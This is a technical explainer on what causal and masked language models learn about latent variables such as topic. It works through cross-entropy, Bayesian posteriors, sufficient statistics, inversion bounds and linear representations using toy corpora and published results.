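# What causal and masked language models learn about the latent structure of text

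## Two ways of training on text, and the idea of a latent variable

A language model is a program that takes part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might fill a gap in it. Developers train it by comparing those probabilities with the word the writer used. Two families of model differ in where the gap lies. A causal (or autoregressive) language model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, predicts each word from the words before it. A masked language model predicts words hidden by the training procedure, using the visible words on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Neither kind of word prediction uses labels for grammar, subject matter or the writer's purpose, yet researchers can recover much of this information from inside trained models. One explanation is that subject and purpose shape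 a writer's words, so a model must infer them in some form to predict those words well.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traces text prediction to Markov, who noticed that a chain of probabilities could model language, and to Shannon, who predicted single characters using a table of what had followed the previous few characters. Such tables soon become too large to store. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a table covering every five-word context would need about 2.4 × 10²² rows. A neural network replaces the table with a computation that compresses the context into a fixed-length list of numbers, and most of what follows is about what that list contains.

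### Tokens, representations and the softmax

A language model reads and predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Byte pair encoding, a common way to choose the tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. BERT uses a similar method, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less".

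From a context $x$ the network computes a vector $f(x)$, its representation of that context. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers for each position in the text. A final matrix, the unembedding, has one row $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, and the inner product $f(x)\cdot u_y$ is that token's score. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

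$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot u_y\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot u_{y'}\big)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

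The context affects the prediction only through $f(x)$, so information the network computes about a passage can influence the next token only if that vector contains it when the unembedding is applied.

### The causal loss and the masked loss

Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Both kinds of model use cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct token. A correct token to which the model gave probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one to which it gave 0.01 contributes 4.6. Buchanan and colleagues point out how closely this resembles the loss for an ordinary classifier, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. For a causal model, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the loss on one text as a sum over its positions. With tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,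 and $x_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$, it is

$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the average. The product of the individual probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so minimising this sum means choosing the model that makes the training text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones (a proof is in the next section).

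A masked model needs a different arrangement. If a network with access to both sides of a word had to predict every word of an intact sentence, the answer would leak in through the layers, and the task would be trivial. The training procedure therefore picks a set of positions $M$, produces a damaged copy $\tilde{x}$ of the text, and scores the model only at the chosen positions:

$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

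Xiao and Zhu use the sentence "The kitten is chasing the ball" to compare the two. Suppose the procedure hides "is" and "ball".

| Token to predict | Context for the causal model | Context for the masked model |
|---|---|---|
| The | a start marker only | no prediction scored |
| kitten | The | no prediction scored |
| is | The kitten | The kitten ___ chasing the ___ |
| chasing | The kitten is | no prediction scored |
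| the | The kitten is chasing | no prediction scored |
| ball | The kitten is chasing the | The kitten ___ chasing the ___ |

The causal model makes six predictions from six different contexts. The masked model makes two, both from the same masked sentence, and neither prediction is conditioned on the other. Which model has more context depends on the word, although people often describe masked models as having more. The masked model has more for "is" because it can use "chasing", which comes after the gap. It has less for "ball" because nothing follows the last word and "is" is masked, while the causal model can use "is".

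BERT's original training procedure selects 15% of token positions at random, and the model has to predict the original token at each one. The procedure replaces a selected token with a special mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. The BERT paper illustrates this with "my dog is hairy". If the procedure selects the fourth token, the model receives "my dog is" followed by the mask symbol, "my dog is apple", or the original sentence. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one expects about 120 mask symbols, 15 random tokens, 15 unchanged tokens that still count towards the loss, and 850 tokens that do not count towards it.

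Devlin and colleagues had a practical reason for the mixture. The mask symbol never occurs in the texts that a model handles once training on masked text is over, and they wanted to soften that mismatch. They also argued that a network that cannot tell genuine tokens from replacements has to keep a context-dependent representation of every token, including those it could otherwise ignore. Most later masked models copied the recipe, but the evidence for it is weak. When *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) compared variants, the 80-10-10 mixture did worse on later tasks than the mask symbol alone, with one exception, a sentiment test. (BERT also trained on a second task, judging whether one passage really followed another. Xiao and Zhu report that its successor RoBERTa dropped this without loss once training was scaled up.)

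### Guessing the subject of an article

Suppose a newspaper prints 60% political articles and 40% sports articles, and a reader sees that one of them begins "The race". The article's subject is a latent variable: an unobserved quantity $z$ that helped to shape the words. The reader's starting probabilities, 60% and 40%, are the prior, $p(z)$. Suppose also that 3% of sports articles and 1% of political ones open with these two words. Bayes' rule combines the prior with this evidence to give the posterior, the probability of each subject given the text $x$ seen so far:

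$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'}p(x\mid z')\,p(z')}$$

For sport the numerator is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012, and for politics it is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so the posterior is two thirds sport and one third politics. The optimal classifier, or Bayes classifier, picks the label with the highest true posterior probability. Here it picks sport and is wrong about one such article in three, which is the lowest error rate possible for a rule that uses only those two words.

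Now let the reader guess the next word. Say that "for" follows "The race" in 5% of the sports articles that begin this way and in 35% of the political ones. The probability of "for" is the average of the two figures, weighted by the posterior: ⅔ × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.35 = 0.15. In general,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

If the next word is "for", applying Bayes' rule again lowers the probability of sport to 22% and raises that of politics to 78%. The same formula holds for a masked model, with the damaged text $\tilde{x}$ in place of the preceding words.

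BERT's recipe contains a small latent variable of its own: whether an ordinary token shown at a selected position is the original or a random substitute. The two are equally likely beforehand, and nothing in the input marks which it is. Suppose the input is "my dog is apple", and "apple" has a one in a million chance of being the genuine fourth word. A random draw from 30,000 tokens produces "apple" with a probability of about 33 in a million, so the posterior is roughly 97% in favour of a substitute, and the best prediction spreads nearly all its probability over other words. If the fourth word is instead "hairy", with a genuine probability of 1%, the posterior is over 99% in favour of the original. The lowest-loss prediction therefore depends on this posterior.

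Real text has many latent variables at once. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a discrete latent variable whose values people can interpret, such as tense, plurality, sentiment, syntactic role or topic. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, bundle all such concepts into one variable $c$, with any causal links among its parts, and assume that the context and the next token are related only through it:

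$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

This assumption is much stronger than the newspaper example needed, because $p(y\mid c)$ does not include $x$. It would be false if $c$ were only the subject of the article, since grammar limits which words can follow "The race" whatever the subject. It becomes plausible when $c$ also includes the grammatical state of the sentence and everything else in the context that bears on the next token, but this makes $c$ enormous. Liu and colleagues also allow for concepts that the text does not settle, such as a speaker's intent or tone. For those, even a perfect reader's posterior stays spread over several values.

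### Reading a representation with a probe

To find out whether a network's representations carry information about a latent variable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes those representations as input. They collect labelled texts, such as articles marked as sport or politics, run them through the network with its parameters frozen, and save the vector $f(x)$ for each. Then they fit the probe to predict the label from the vector and test it on new texts. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, mostly use a single linear layer followed by a softmax. This probe has the same form as the model's own output layer, but with one row of weights per label instead of one per token. They keep the probe simple so that the information has to come from the language model. A large enough probe could infer the label itself from a vector that merely listed the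 words. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not whether the network uses it to make predictions.

### The thesis and its origins

The explanation sketched at the start combines three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that prediction requires inference about latent variables. The true probability of the next token is an average weighted by the posterior, so a model that comes close to the true probabilities must behave as if it had computed that posterior. The second is that the network stores the inference, so that its representation $f(x)$ holds the posterior, or something equivalent to it, in a form that a probe can recover. The third is that what the network stores amounts to meaning, so that a system that has inferred the topic, syntax and intent behind a text has at least partly understood it. Zhang and colleagues argue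 for the first two claims. They reason that the representation in a perfect next-token predictor must be a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the context that predicts the next token as well as the whole context does, and that in several kinds of data the posterior is such a summary. People more often assume the third claim than argue for it. Xiao and Zhu, for instance, describe the idea common to BERT and GPT as reaching general language understanding by predicting masked or future words.

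Each claim needs its own evidence. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that good predictions do not fully determine the representation behind them. If the unembedding maps some direction to zero, a model's representation can vary freely in that direction while its predictions stay optimal, because the token probabilities do not change. Even if a network had an exact posterior over "sport" and "politics", that would not settle whether the word "race" means anything to it.

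The idea grew out of models much simpler than today's. Topic models, most notably Latent Dirichlet Allocation (2003), treat a document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, and they use Bayesian methods to infer the mixture explicitly. In the early 2010s, researchers trained one vector per word on simple prediction tasks, with no topics or concepts built in, and still found regularities. For example, subtracting the vector for "women" from that for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". In Liu and colleagues' latent-variable interpretation, the words in each pair differ in a single concept, gender, and the vector difference shared by the two pairs reflects that concept.

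Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, connected topic models to large language models. They started from the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same under any reordering. Such a sequence behaves as if someone had picked a hidden distribution and drawn every item from it independently, so predicting the next item well means inferring that distribution from the items so far. Sentences are not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ. But word order matters much less to a document's topic, and the researchers thought exchangeability was a reasonable starting assumption for topics. Their probes recovered topics from language models' representations of both synthetic and natural documents. Zhang, Li and Griffiths then extended the argument to sequences in which order matters, where the latent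 variable is a state that changes from one token to the next.

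## From cross-entropy to inference about the latent variable

Five steps lead from the training loss to the claim that a good predictor of words can also serve as a good classifier of what lies behind them. They are easiest to follow in a corpus small enough to work out by hand. Half of its texts are about cooking and half about chemistry, and its vocabulary has three words. The writer draws every word independently, with probabilities that depend only on the topic:

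| Topic | salt | pan | acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chemistry | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a text begins with "pan". By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of cooking is (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5/6. The probability that the next word is "pan" again is therefore 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.433. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "salt" and 0.167 for "acid". Before the first word appeared, the three probabilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

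### Step 1: the loss is lowest at the true probabilities

Take a single context $x$, with true next-token probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ and model probabilities $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(y\mid x)$ splits the expected loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

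The entropy measures how unpredictable the writer is, and no change to the model affects it. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. The proof uses the fact that $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=p_\theta/p$ gives

$$-\text{KL}=\sum_y p\,\log\frac{p_\theta}{p}\;\le\;\sum_y p\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p}-1\right)\le 1-1=0$$

So the loss is at its minimum exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The excess risk, $e$, is the average of the KL term over all contexts. After "pan" in the toy corpus, the entropy is 1.028 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A model that ignored the context and kept predicting 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would have an expected loss of 1.089 nats there, of which 0.061 is excess.

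A real network may be unable to reach this minimum. Its representation has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the softmax cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, worked out what the optimum guarantees in that case. Differentiating the loss with respect to $f(x)$ and setting the result to zero gives

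$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,u_y=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,u_y$$

The average unembedding vector is then the same under the model's probabilities as under the true ones, though the probabilities of individual tokens may differ. The steps below assume the network is expressive enough to match the true probabilities.

A causal model's summed loss is the negative log probability of the text, so the same identity holds for whole texts. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) write the expected loss on a text as the entropy of the text distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. A masked model's loss splits in the same way at each hidden position, but the sum over those positions is not in general the negative log probability of any text.

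### Step 2: the true probabilities average over the latent variable

Nothing so far has mentioned topics. They enter through the assumption of Liu and colleagues that the context bears on the next token only through the latent variable $c$. Then $p(y\mid c,x)=p(y\mid c)$, and the average weighted by the posterior becomes

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The toy corpus satisfies the assumption because the writer consults only the topic. A model that minimizes the loss must therefore output an average of the cooking and chemistry probability columns, weighted by the posterior.

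It is easy to misread this as saying that training looks for the most probable meaning of a text. The quantity that training maximises is the probability of the words. In the toy corpus the true value of that quantity is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{z}p(z)\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid z)$$

where $z$ is the topic. The sum over $z$ removes the topic, so no topic label appears in the loss and training never picks one. In fact picking one makes the loss worse. A model that decided on cooking after seeing "pan" would predict 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and its expected loss there would exceed the minimum by 0.023 nats. The best prediction keeps one sixth of its weight on chemistry.

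The loss is also the same for two latent variables that produce the same distribution of texts. For example, splitting the topic "cooking" into "lunch" and "dinner", each with cooking's word probabilities, would not change that distribution, so even a perfect predictor would not need to separate the two.

Matching the text also doesn't favour truth over error. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues point out that pretraining rewards continuations that make later tokens predictable, whether or not they are correct. They measured whether 16 open models' uncertainty about the answer to a problem fell together with the surprisal (negative log probability) of the correct answer as the models wrote out their reasoning. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was −0.32 after pretraining alone and 0.76 in the version further trained to follow instructions.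 The pretrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, however, already had a correlation of 0.78. In terms of latent variables, the posterior behind a pretrained model's predictions is about what a writer would put next, and the correct answer affects it only to the extent that it affected what the writers wrote.

### Step 3: the posterior is a sufficient summary

In the formula from step 2, the context appears only inside $p(c\mid x)$. Two contexts with the same posterior have the same next-token probabilities, however different their words are. The posterior is therefore a predictive sufficient statistic. In symbols, a summary $s$ has this property if

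$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=p\big(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n})\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to work out what a perfect causal model could store for three kinds of data.

For exchangeable data, de Finetti's theorem gives the following formula, where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter of the hidden distribution:

$$p(x_{1:N})=\int \prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A summary that keeps all the information in the data about $\theta$ is then enough. For flips of a coin with unknown bias, the summary is the number of flips and the number of heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the probability of another head after 7 heads in 10 flips is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.667, regardless of the order of the flips. For numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the summary is their count, mean and variance.

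Latent-state models have a hidden state that changes from token to token, as the grammatical state of a sentence does. Here the summary is the posterior over the state that will produce the next token:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid z_{n+1})\,p(z_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})\,dz_{n+1}$$

If the states are discrete, the integral becomes a sum and the model is a hidden Markov model. The toy corpus becomes an example if the topic has a 10% chance of switching between one word and the next. After "pan", the posterior probability that the topic of that word is cooking is still 5/6. For the next word, it is 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.767, which lowers the probability of another "pan" from 0.433 to 0.407. A perfect predictor has to account for both the switching and the evidence in the words.

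With discrete hypotheses, one of a finite set of sources produced the whole sequence, and the summary is the posterior over sources:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_{h}p(x_{n+1}\mid h)\,p(h\mid x_{1:n})$$

The original toy corpus is of this kind. Every "pan" multiplies the odds of cooking by 5, every "acid" divides them by 5, and "salt" leaves them unchanged. If $d$ is the number of pans minus the number of acids, the posterior for cooking is $5^d/(1+5^d)$. A network processing a thousand-word text could store only the integer $d$ without losing accuracy.

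A representation that leaves out something the prediction depends on has a cost, and *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* gives its exact size. Suppose the network maps several contexts to the same vector $z$. The best it can then do is predict the average of their true distributions, $\bar p(\cdot\mid z)$, and the excess risk is

$$e=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot\mid z)\big)\big]$$

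On the toy corpus, a network that gave all three one-word contexts the same vector would have an excess of 0.061 nats after both "pan" and "acid" and zero after "salt", which is 0.037 on average. No improvement to the output layer could remove this excess, because the vector no longer contains the information that distinguishes the contexts. The same formula covers tokens outside a model's context window, where the lossy summary is the text still in the window. For example, the model loses information about the topic if the only evidence for it was in an opening paragraph that the model can no longer read.

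None of this means that a network must store the posterior. Zhang and colleagues write that the embedding "need only" capture it, and a network that copied the entire context into its representation would also have a sufficient summary. A later section describes their experiments on what trained networks do. Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, define more precisely what prediction requires. They group together all histories that have the same distribution over futures, call each group a "causal state" (the name has nothing to do with causal language models), and show that these states are the unique minimal summary for accurate prediction. In the toy corpus, "pan", "pan salt" and "acid pan pan" all belong to the same state, with $d=1$. A follow-up, *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, notes that such sufficient states allow optimal prediction under any reasonable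 loss function. A perfect predictor of the whole future must therefore keep these states distinct, but cross-entropy does not prevent it from storing other things.

### Step 4: the token probabilities give back the posterior

To show that a good predictor has the posterior available, one has to run step 2 backwards. Write $\pi$ for the posterior probability of cooking. The probability of "pan" is

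$$P(\text{pan})=0.5\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.1+0.4\,\pi \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{P(\text{pan})-0.1}{0.4}$$

Someone who knew the table of word probabilities and saw that a perfect model gave "pan" a probability of 0.433 could work out that the posterior was 5/6 without reading the text. The probability of "salt" would not help, since it is 0.4 under either topic. If each of the three words had the same probability under cooking as under chemistry, the predictions would be the same whatever the posterior was, and nobody could infer anything about the topic from them.

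With more topics and more words, the table becomes a matrix $W$, with one column for each value of $c$ listing the token probabilities under that value. By step 2, the vector of token probabilities is $W$ times the vector of posterior probabilities. The token probabilities therefore determine the posterior uniquely if $W$ has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others.

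Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, proved a general version of this that covers images as well as text. In their setup, a model learns to predict one part of the data, $X_2$, from another part, $X_1$, and is later used to predict a label $Y$. In one of their examples, $X_2$ is the background colour of a photograph and $Y$ is whether it shows desert, forest or sea. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $Y$, the best prediction of $X_2$ is an average of its expected values under each label, weighted by the posterior for $Y$. If those expected values satisfy the rank condition, the posterior is a linear function of the prediction, however complicated its dependence on $X_1$. Taking $X_2$ to be the next token, written as a vector with a one in that token's position and zeros elsewhere, gives the inversion above. Once the prediction is available, fitting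 a classifier for $k$ labels takes fewer labelled examples, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$.

The rank condition is easy to violate. It fails if we add a third topic to the toy corpus, food science, whose word probabilities (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) are halfway between those of the other two. If all three topics are equally common, the posterior for food science is 33% after "salt salt" and 47% after "pan acid", but the next-word probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in both cases, so the posterior can't be calculated from them.

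This example also limits Zhang and colleagues' result for exchangeable data. They conclude that the representation in a perfect next-token predictor must contain a full sufficient statistic for the unknown distribution, because predictive sufficiency and ordinary sufficiency coincide for exchangeable sequences. But that equivalence requires a summary that predicts the whole future, and *Predictive Latents* stresses that sufficiency for one token is weaker. The probability that the next two words are both "pan" is 0.117 after "salt salt" and 0.111 after "pan acid", so the two contexts differ in what they imply about later text. A vector that held only the next-word probabilities would predict the next word perfectly but miss this difference. A causal model must eventually account for it to predict later words, but it could do so by going back to the earlier tokens when it reaches those words.

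### Step 5: a low loss gives a good classifier

Real models are never exactly optimal, so the argument needs a version for models that are merely close. Pinsker's inequality bounds the differences between two sets of probabilities in terms of their KL divergence:

$$\sum_y\big|p_\theta(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x)\big|\le\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

Because the square root is concave, averaging over contexts preserves the bound, and the mean total error is at most $\sqrt{2e}$. Suppose a model of the toy corpus has an excess risk of 0.001 nats. Its errors on the three words then add up to at most 0.0447 on average. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so overestimates and underestimates balance, and the average error on "pan" is at most half the total, or 0.0224. The inversion in step 4 divides this by 0.4, so the average error in the recovered posterior $\hat\pi$ is at most 0.056.

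A plug-in classifier uses the estimate $\hat\pi$ in place of the true posterior $\pi$, choosing cooking when $\hat\pi$ is above one half and chemistry otherwise. It can differ from the optimal classifier, which uses $\pi$, only when $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ lie on opposite sides of one half. In that case $|\pi-\tfrac12| \le |\hat\pi-\pi|$, so the wrong choice raises the probability of an error by $|2\pi-1| \le 2|\hat\pi-\pi|$. The plug-in classifier's error rate therefore exceeds the optimal one by at most 2 × 0.056 = 0.112.

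For any number of latent values the result has the form

$$\text{excess classification error}\;\le\;C\sqrt{2e}$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which the inversion can magnify errors in the token probabilities. In the toy corpus $C$ is 1/0.4 = 2.5. Someone who knows only one word of the text will misclassify 30% of texts at best, so the guarantee for the plug-in classifier is an error rate of at most 41.2%.

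That guarantee is very loose. For the classifier to change its answer after "pan", the model's probability for another "pan" would have to fall from 0.433 to 0.3. With one-word contexts, this mistake alone would add about 0.012 nats to the average loss, twelve times the excess assumed above. At the assumed excess, the classifier would make no extra errors. The bound allows for the worst case, in which many contexts have posteriors close to one half and small errors in the model's probabilities change the classifier's answer. Because the bound also depends on the square root of the excess risk, making it ten times tighter requires an excess risk a hundred times smaller.

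### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi and colleagues reached a similar bound without assuming any latent variable. They observed that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. To tell whether a film review is favourable, one can append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. More generally, one can assign a weight to every word in the vocabulary and classify by the sign of the weighted sum of next-word probabilities. This works for the topics of the toy corpus because the probability of "pan" minus that of "acid" is positive exactly when cooking is the likelier topic.

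They call a task $(\tau,B)$-natural if some choice of weights, none larger than $B$ in size, achieves a classification loss of at most $\tau$ when applied to the true next-word probabilities. For a model with excess risk $e$, the loss on such a task is then at most

$$\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2e}{\gamma}}$$

This is useful only under three conditions. First, the task must be solvable from next-word probabilities, or $\tau$ will be large. Second, the informative words must be reasonably probable. If "good" and "bad" rarely come next, only large weights can bring out the difference between them, and large weights increase $B$. This may be why adding a prompt such as "This movie is" helps. Third, the task's texts must be common in the training corpus, and $\gamma$ measures how common they are. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus, $\gamma$ is 0.001, and in the worst case the model makes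 all its errors on them.

For example, if $B=10$ and $e=0.001$, the square-root term is 0.45 when the task's texts have the same distribution as the corpus, so that $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma=0.001$, the term is 14, and the bound guarantees nothing useful, because a classifier that always returns a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a refined bound that is much tighter when a model's errors are spread evenly over different kinds of text.

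Their main assumption can be tested experimentally, at least approximately. They used a small version of GPT-2, taking its predicted probabilities in place of the unknown true ones, and trained linear classifiers to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive and to sort news articles into four categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One or two words per class | Up to 30 chosen words | Full 768-number representation | Fine-tuned model |
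|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78.7 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| Film reviews, with prompt | 79.1 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| News | 75.4 | 83.8 | 90.7 | 94.5 |
| News, with prompt | 75.1 | 86.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |

The probabilities of about 30 words are enough to achieve most of the accuracy, which supports the idea of sentence completion. But the full representation did better in every row, and Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully explain this advantage.

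This result assumes less about how text is generated than the derivation from latent variables does, but more about the task. It does not require the next token to be independent of the context given the label, but it applies only to labels that the next word reveals. Other labels still require an argument about posteriors.

### Where the chain breaks

The inversion in step 4 divides by the difference between the topics' word probabilities, so it works badly for latent variables that have little effect on the next word. If "pan" in the toy corpus instead has a probability of 0.32 in cooking and 0.28 in chemistry, with "acid" the other way round, the constant $C$ rises from 2.5 to 25. An excess risk of 0.001 then gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative.

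In this case, an ideal reader would be over 99% sure of the right topic after 2,000 words in about nine texts out of ten. But even knowing the topic for certain would improve the prediction of the next word by only 0.0013 nats, compared with 0.146 in the original corpus. A model that had learned nothing about the topic could therefore have a nearly perfect loss, so the problem is more than a weakness in the proof. Zhao, Chen and Du (2023), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, found a related dependence for the final layer of a trained network. Their guarantee that pretraining reduces the need for labelled data weakens as that layer's least singular value, the smallest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, approaches zero.

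Finite data cause a problem earlier in the chain, because step 1 concerns the expected loss over all the text the source could produce, whereas training uses a sample. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and successful optimisation. The assumption of enough data would be very demanding if we estimated the probabilities separately for every context by counting. With $V$ possible tokens and $N$ occurrences of the context, the excess risk is roughly $(V-1)/(2N)$ when $N$ is large. For a vocabulary of 30,000, reducing this to 0.001 nats would take about 15 million occurrences of the same context, and most long contexts occur once. A network therefore has to generalise from similar contexts, and the derivation does not establish how well it will do so.

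The size of the excess risk is also hard to determine for natural text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can compute it from the corpus alone. A high loss on a word may mean that the model missed a clue or that the writer had many good options, and separating the two requires human judgement. Even a known average would not show how well the model does on a particular task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the pretraining loss, which averages over every token in every document. When neither a prompt nor anything like it occurs in the training data, the loss on that prompt also depends on factors besides the pretraining loss, such as model size.

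The independence assumption in step 2 is the hardest to defend. Suppose that writers in the toy corpus tend to repeat themselves, so that after "pan" the probability of another "pan" is 0.7 in cooking and 0.3 in chemistry. If the text so far is just "pan", the posterior for cooking is still 5/6, and a perfect model gives the next "pan" a probability of 0.633. Putting this into the old inversion formula gives an impossible posterior of 1.33, because the formula counts repetition as evidence about the topic.

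Lee and colleagues describe exact independence as "rarely satisfied in practice", and most of their paper is about an approximate version. They allow extra latent variables alongside the label, such as the architectural style or window positions in a picture of a building, and measure how much dependence remains once these are known. Their bound on the error grows in proportion to that dependence.

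Adding latent variables helps with independence but makes the inversion harder, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen yes-or-no concepts have 32,768 combinations, more than the 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The matrix $W$ would then have more columns than rows, so some columns must be linear combinations of others, and different posteriors over the full set of concepts can give identical token probabilities. Inverting next-token probabilities can therefore recover a few broad variables, or particular features of the posterior, but not an arbitrary posterior over everything that shaped the text.

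The chain also stops at the token probabilities and leaves open how the network arranges information in its representation. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested how much this matters by training networks with masked prediction on text from artificial grammars, hidden Markov models and an existing language model. Because they knew the source of the text, they could calculate the lowest achievable loss and train the networks until their loss was close to it. Networks with nearly the same loss still performed differently on later classification tasks. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and accuracy kept improving with further training after the loss had levelled off. Linear classifiers trained on the networks' representations outperformed classifiers trained on the true token probabilities. The researchers attribute these differences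 to the training algorithm, which they show tends towards flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) show in *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations* that good pretraining performance can fail to carry over even to a task that depends on a simple function of the representation. They can guarantee that it carries over only under a further assumption about the geometry of the representation space, and they test that assumption empirically.

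## Why the inferred variable should appear as directions in the network

Researchers keep finding that simple geometry is enough to read concepts such as "sport" or "politics" from a network, although a network that predicts perfectly could in principle store the evidence for them in a form that only an elaborate decoder could read. According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models encode human-interpretable concepts as directions in representation space. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence for this hypothesis. First, word pairs that differ in a single concept, such as "men" and "women", have roughly parallel differences between their representations. Second, adding such a difference to a representation, called steering, changes that concept in the model's output, for instance turning a false answer into a truthful one. Third, a linear probe can recover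 the concept's value from the representation.

The output layer is part of the explanation. A network's earlier layers can compute very complicated functions, but the unembedding only takes inner products with the final representation. Any distinction that matters for the next token must therefore change those inner products.

### What the softmax layer fixes

A quantity is identifiable if the optimum of the training objective fixes it uniquely, up to stated transformations. The parameters of a neural network are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) asked instead whether the representation function $f$ is identifiable.

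Suppose two models give every token the same probability in every context, and both use representations of $M$ numbers. Call their representations $f$ and $f'$, and the rows of their unembeddings $u_y$ and $u'_y$. The ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens $a$ and $b$ is the same in both models, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the tokens' scores, so

$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot f(x)=(u'_a-u'_b)\cdot f'(x)$$

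Now choose $M$ pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, $D$ and $D'$. The $M$ equations become $D^\top f(x)=D'^\top f'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x)=(D'^\top)^{-1}D^\top f(x)$$

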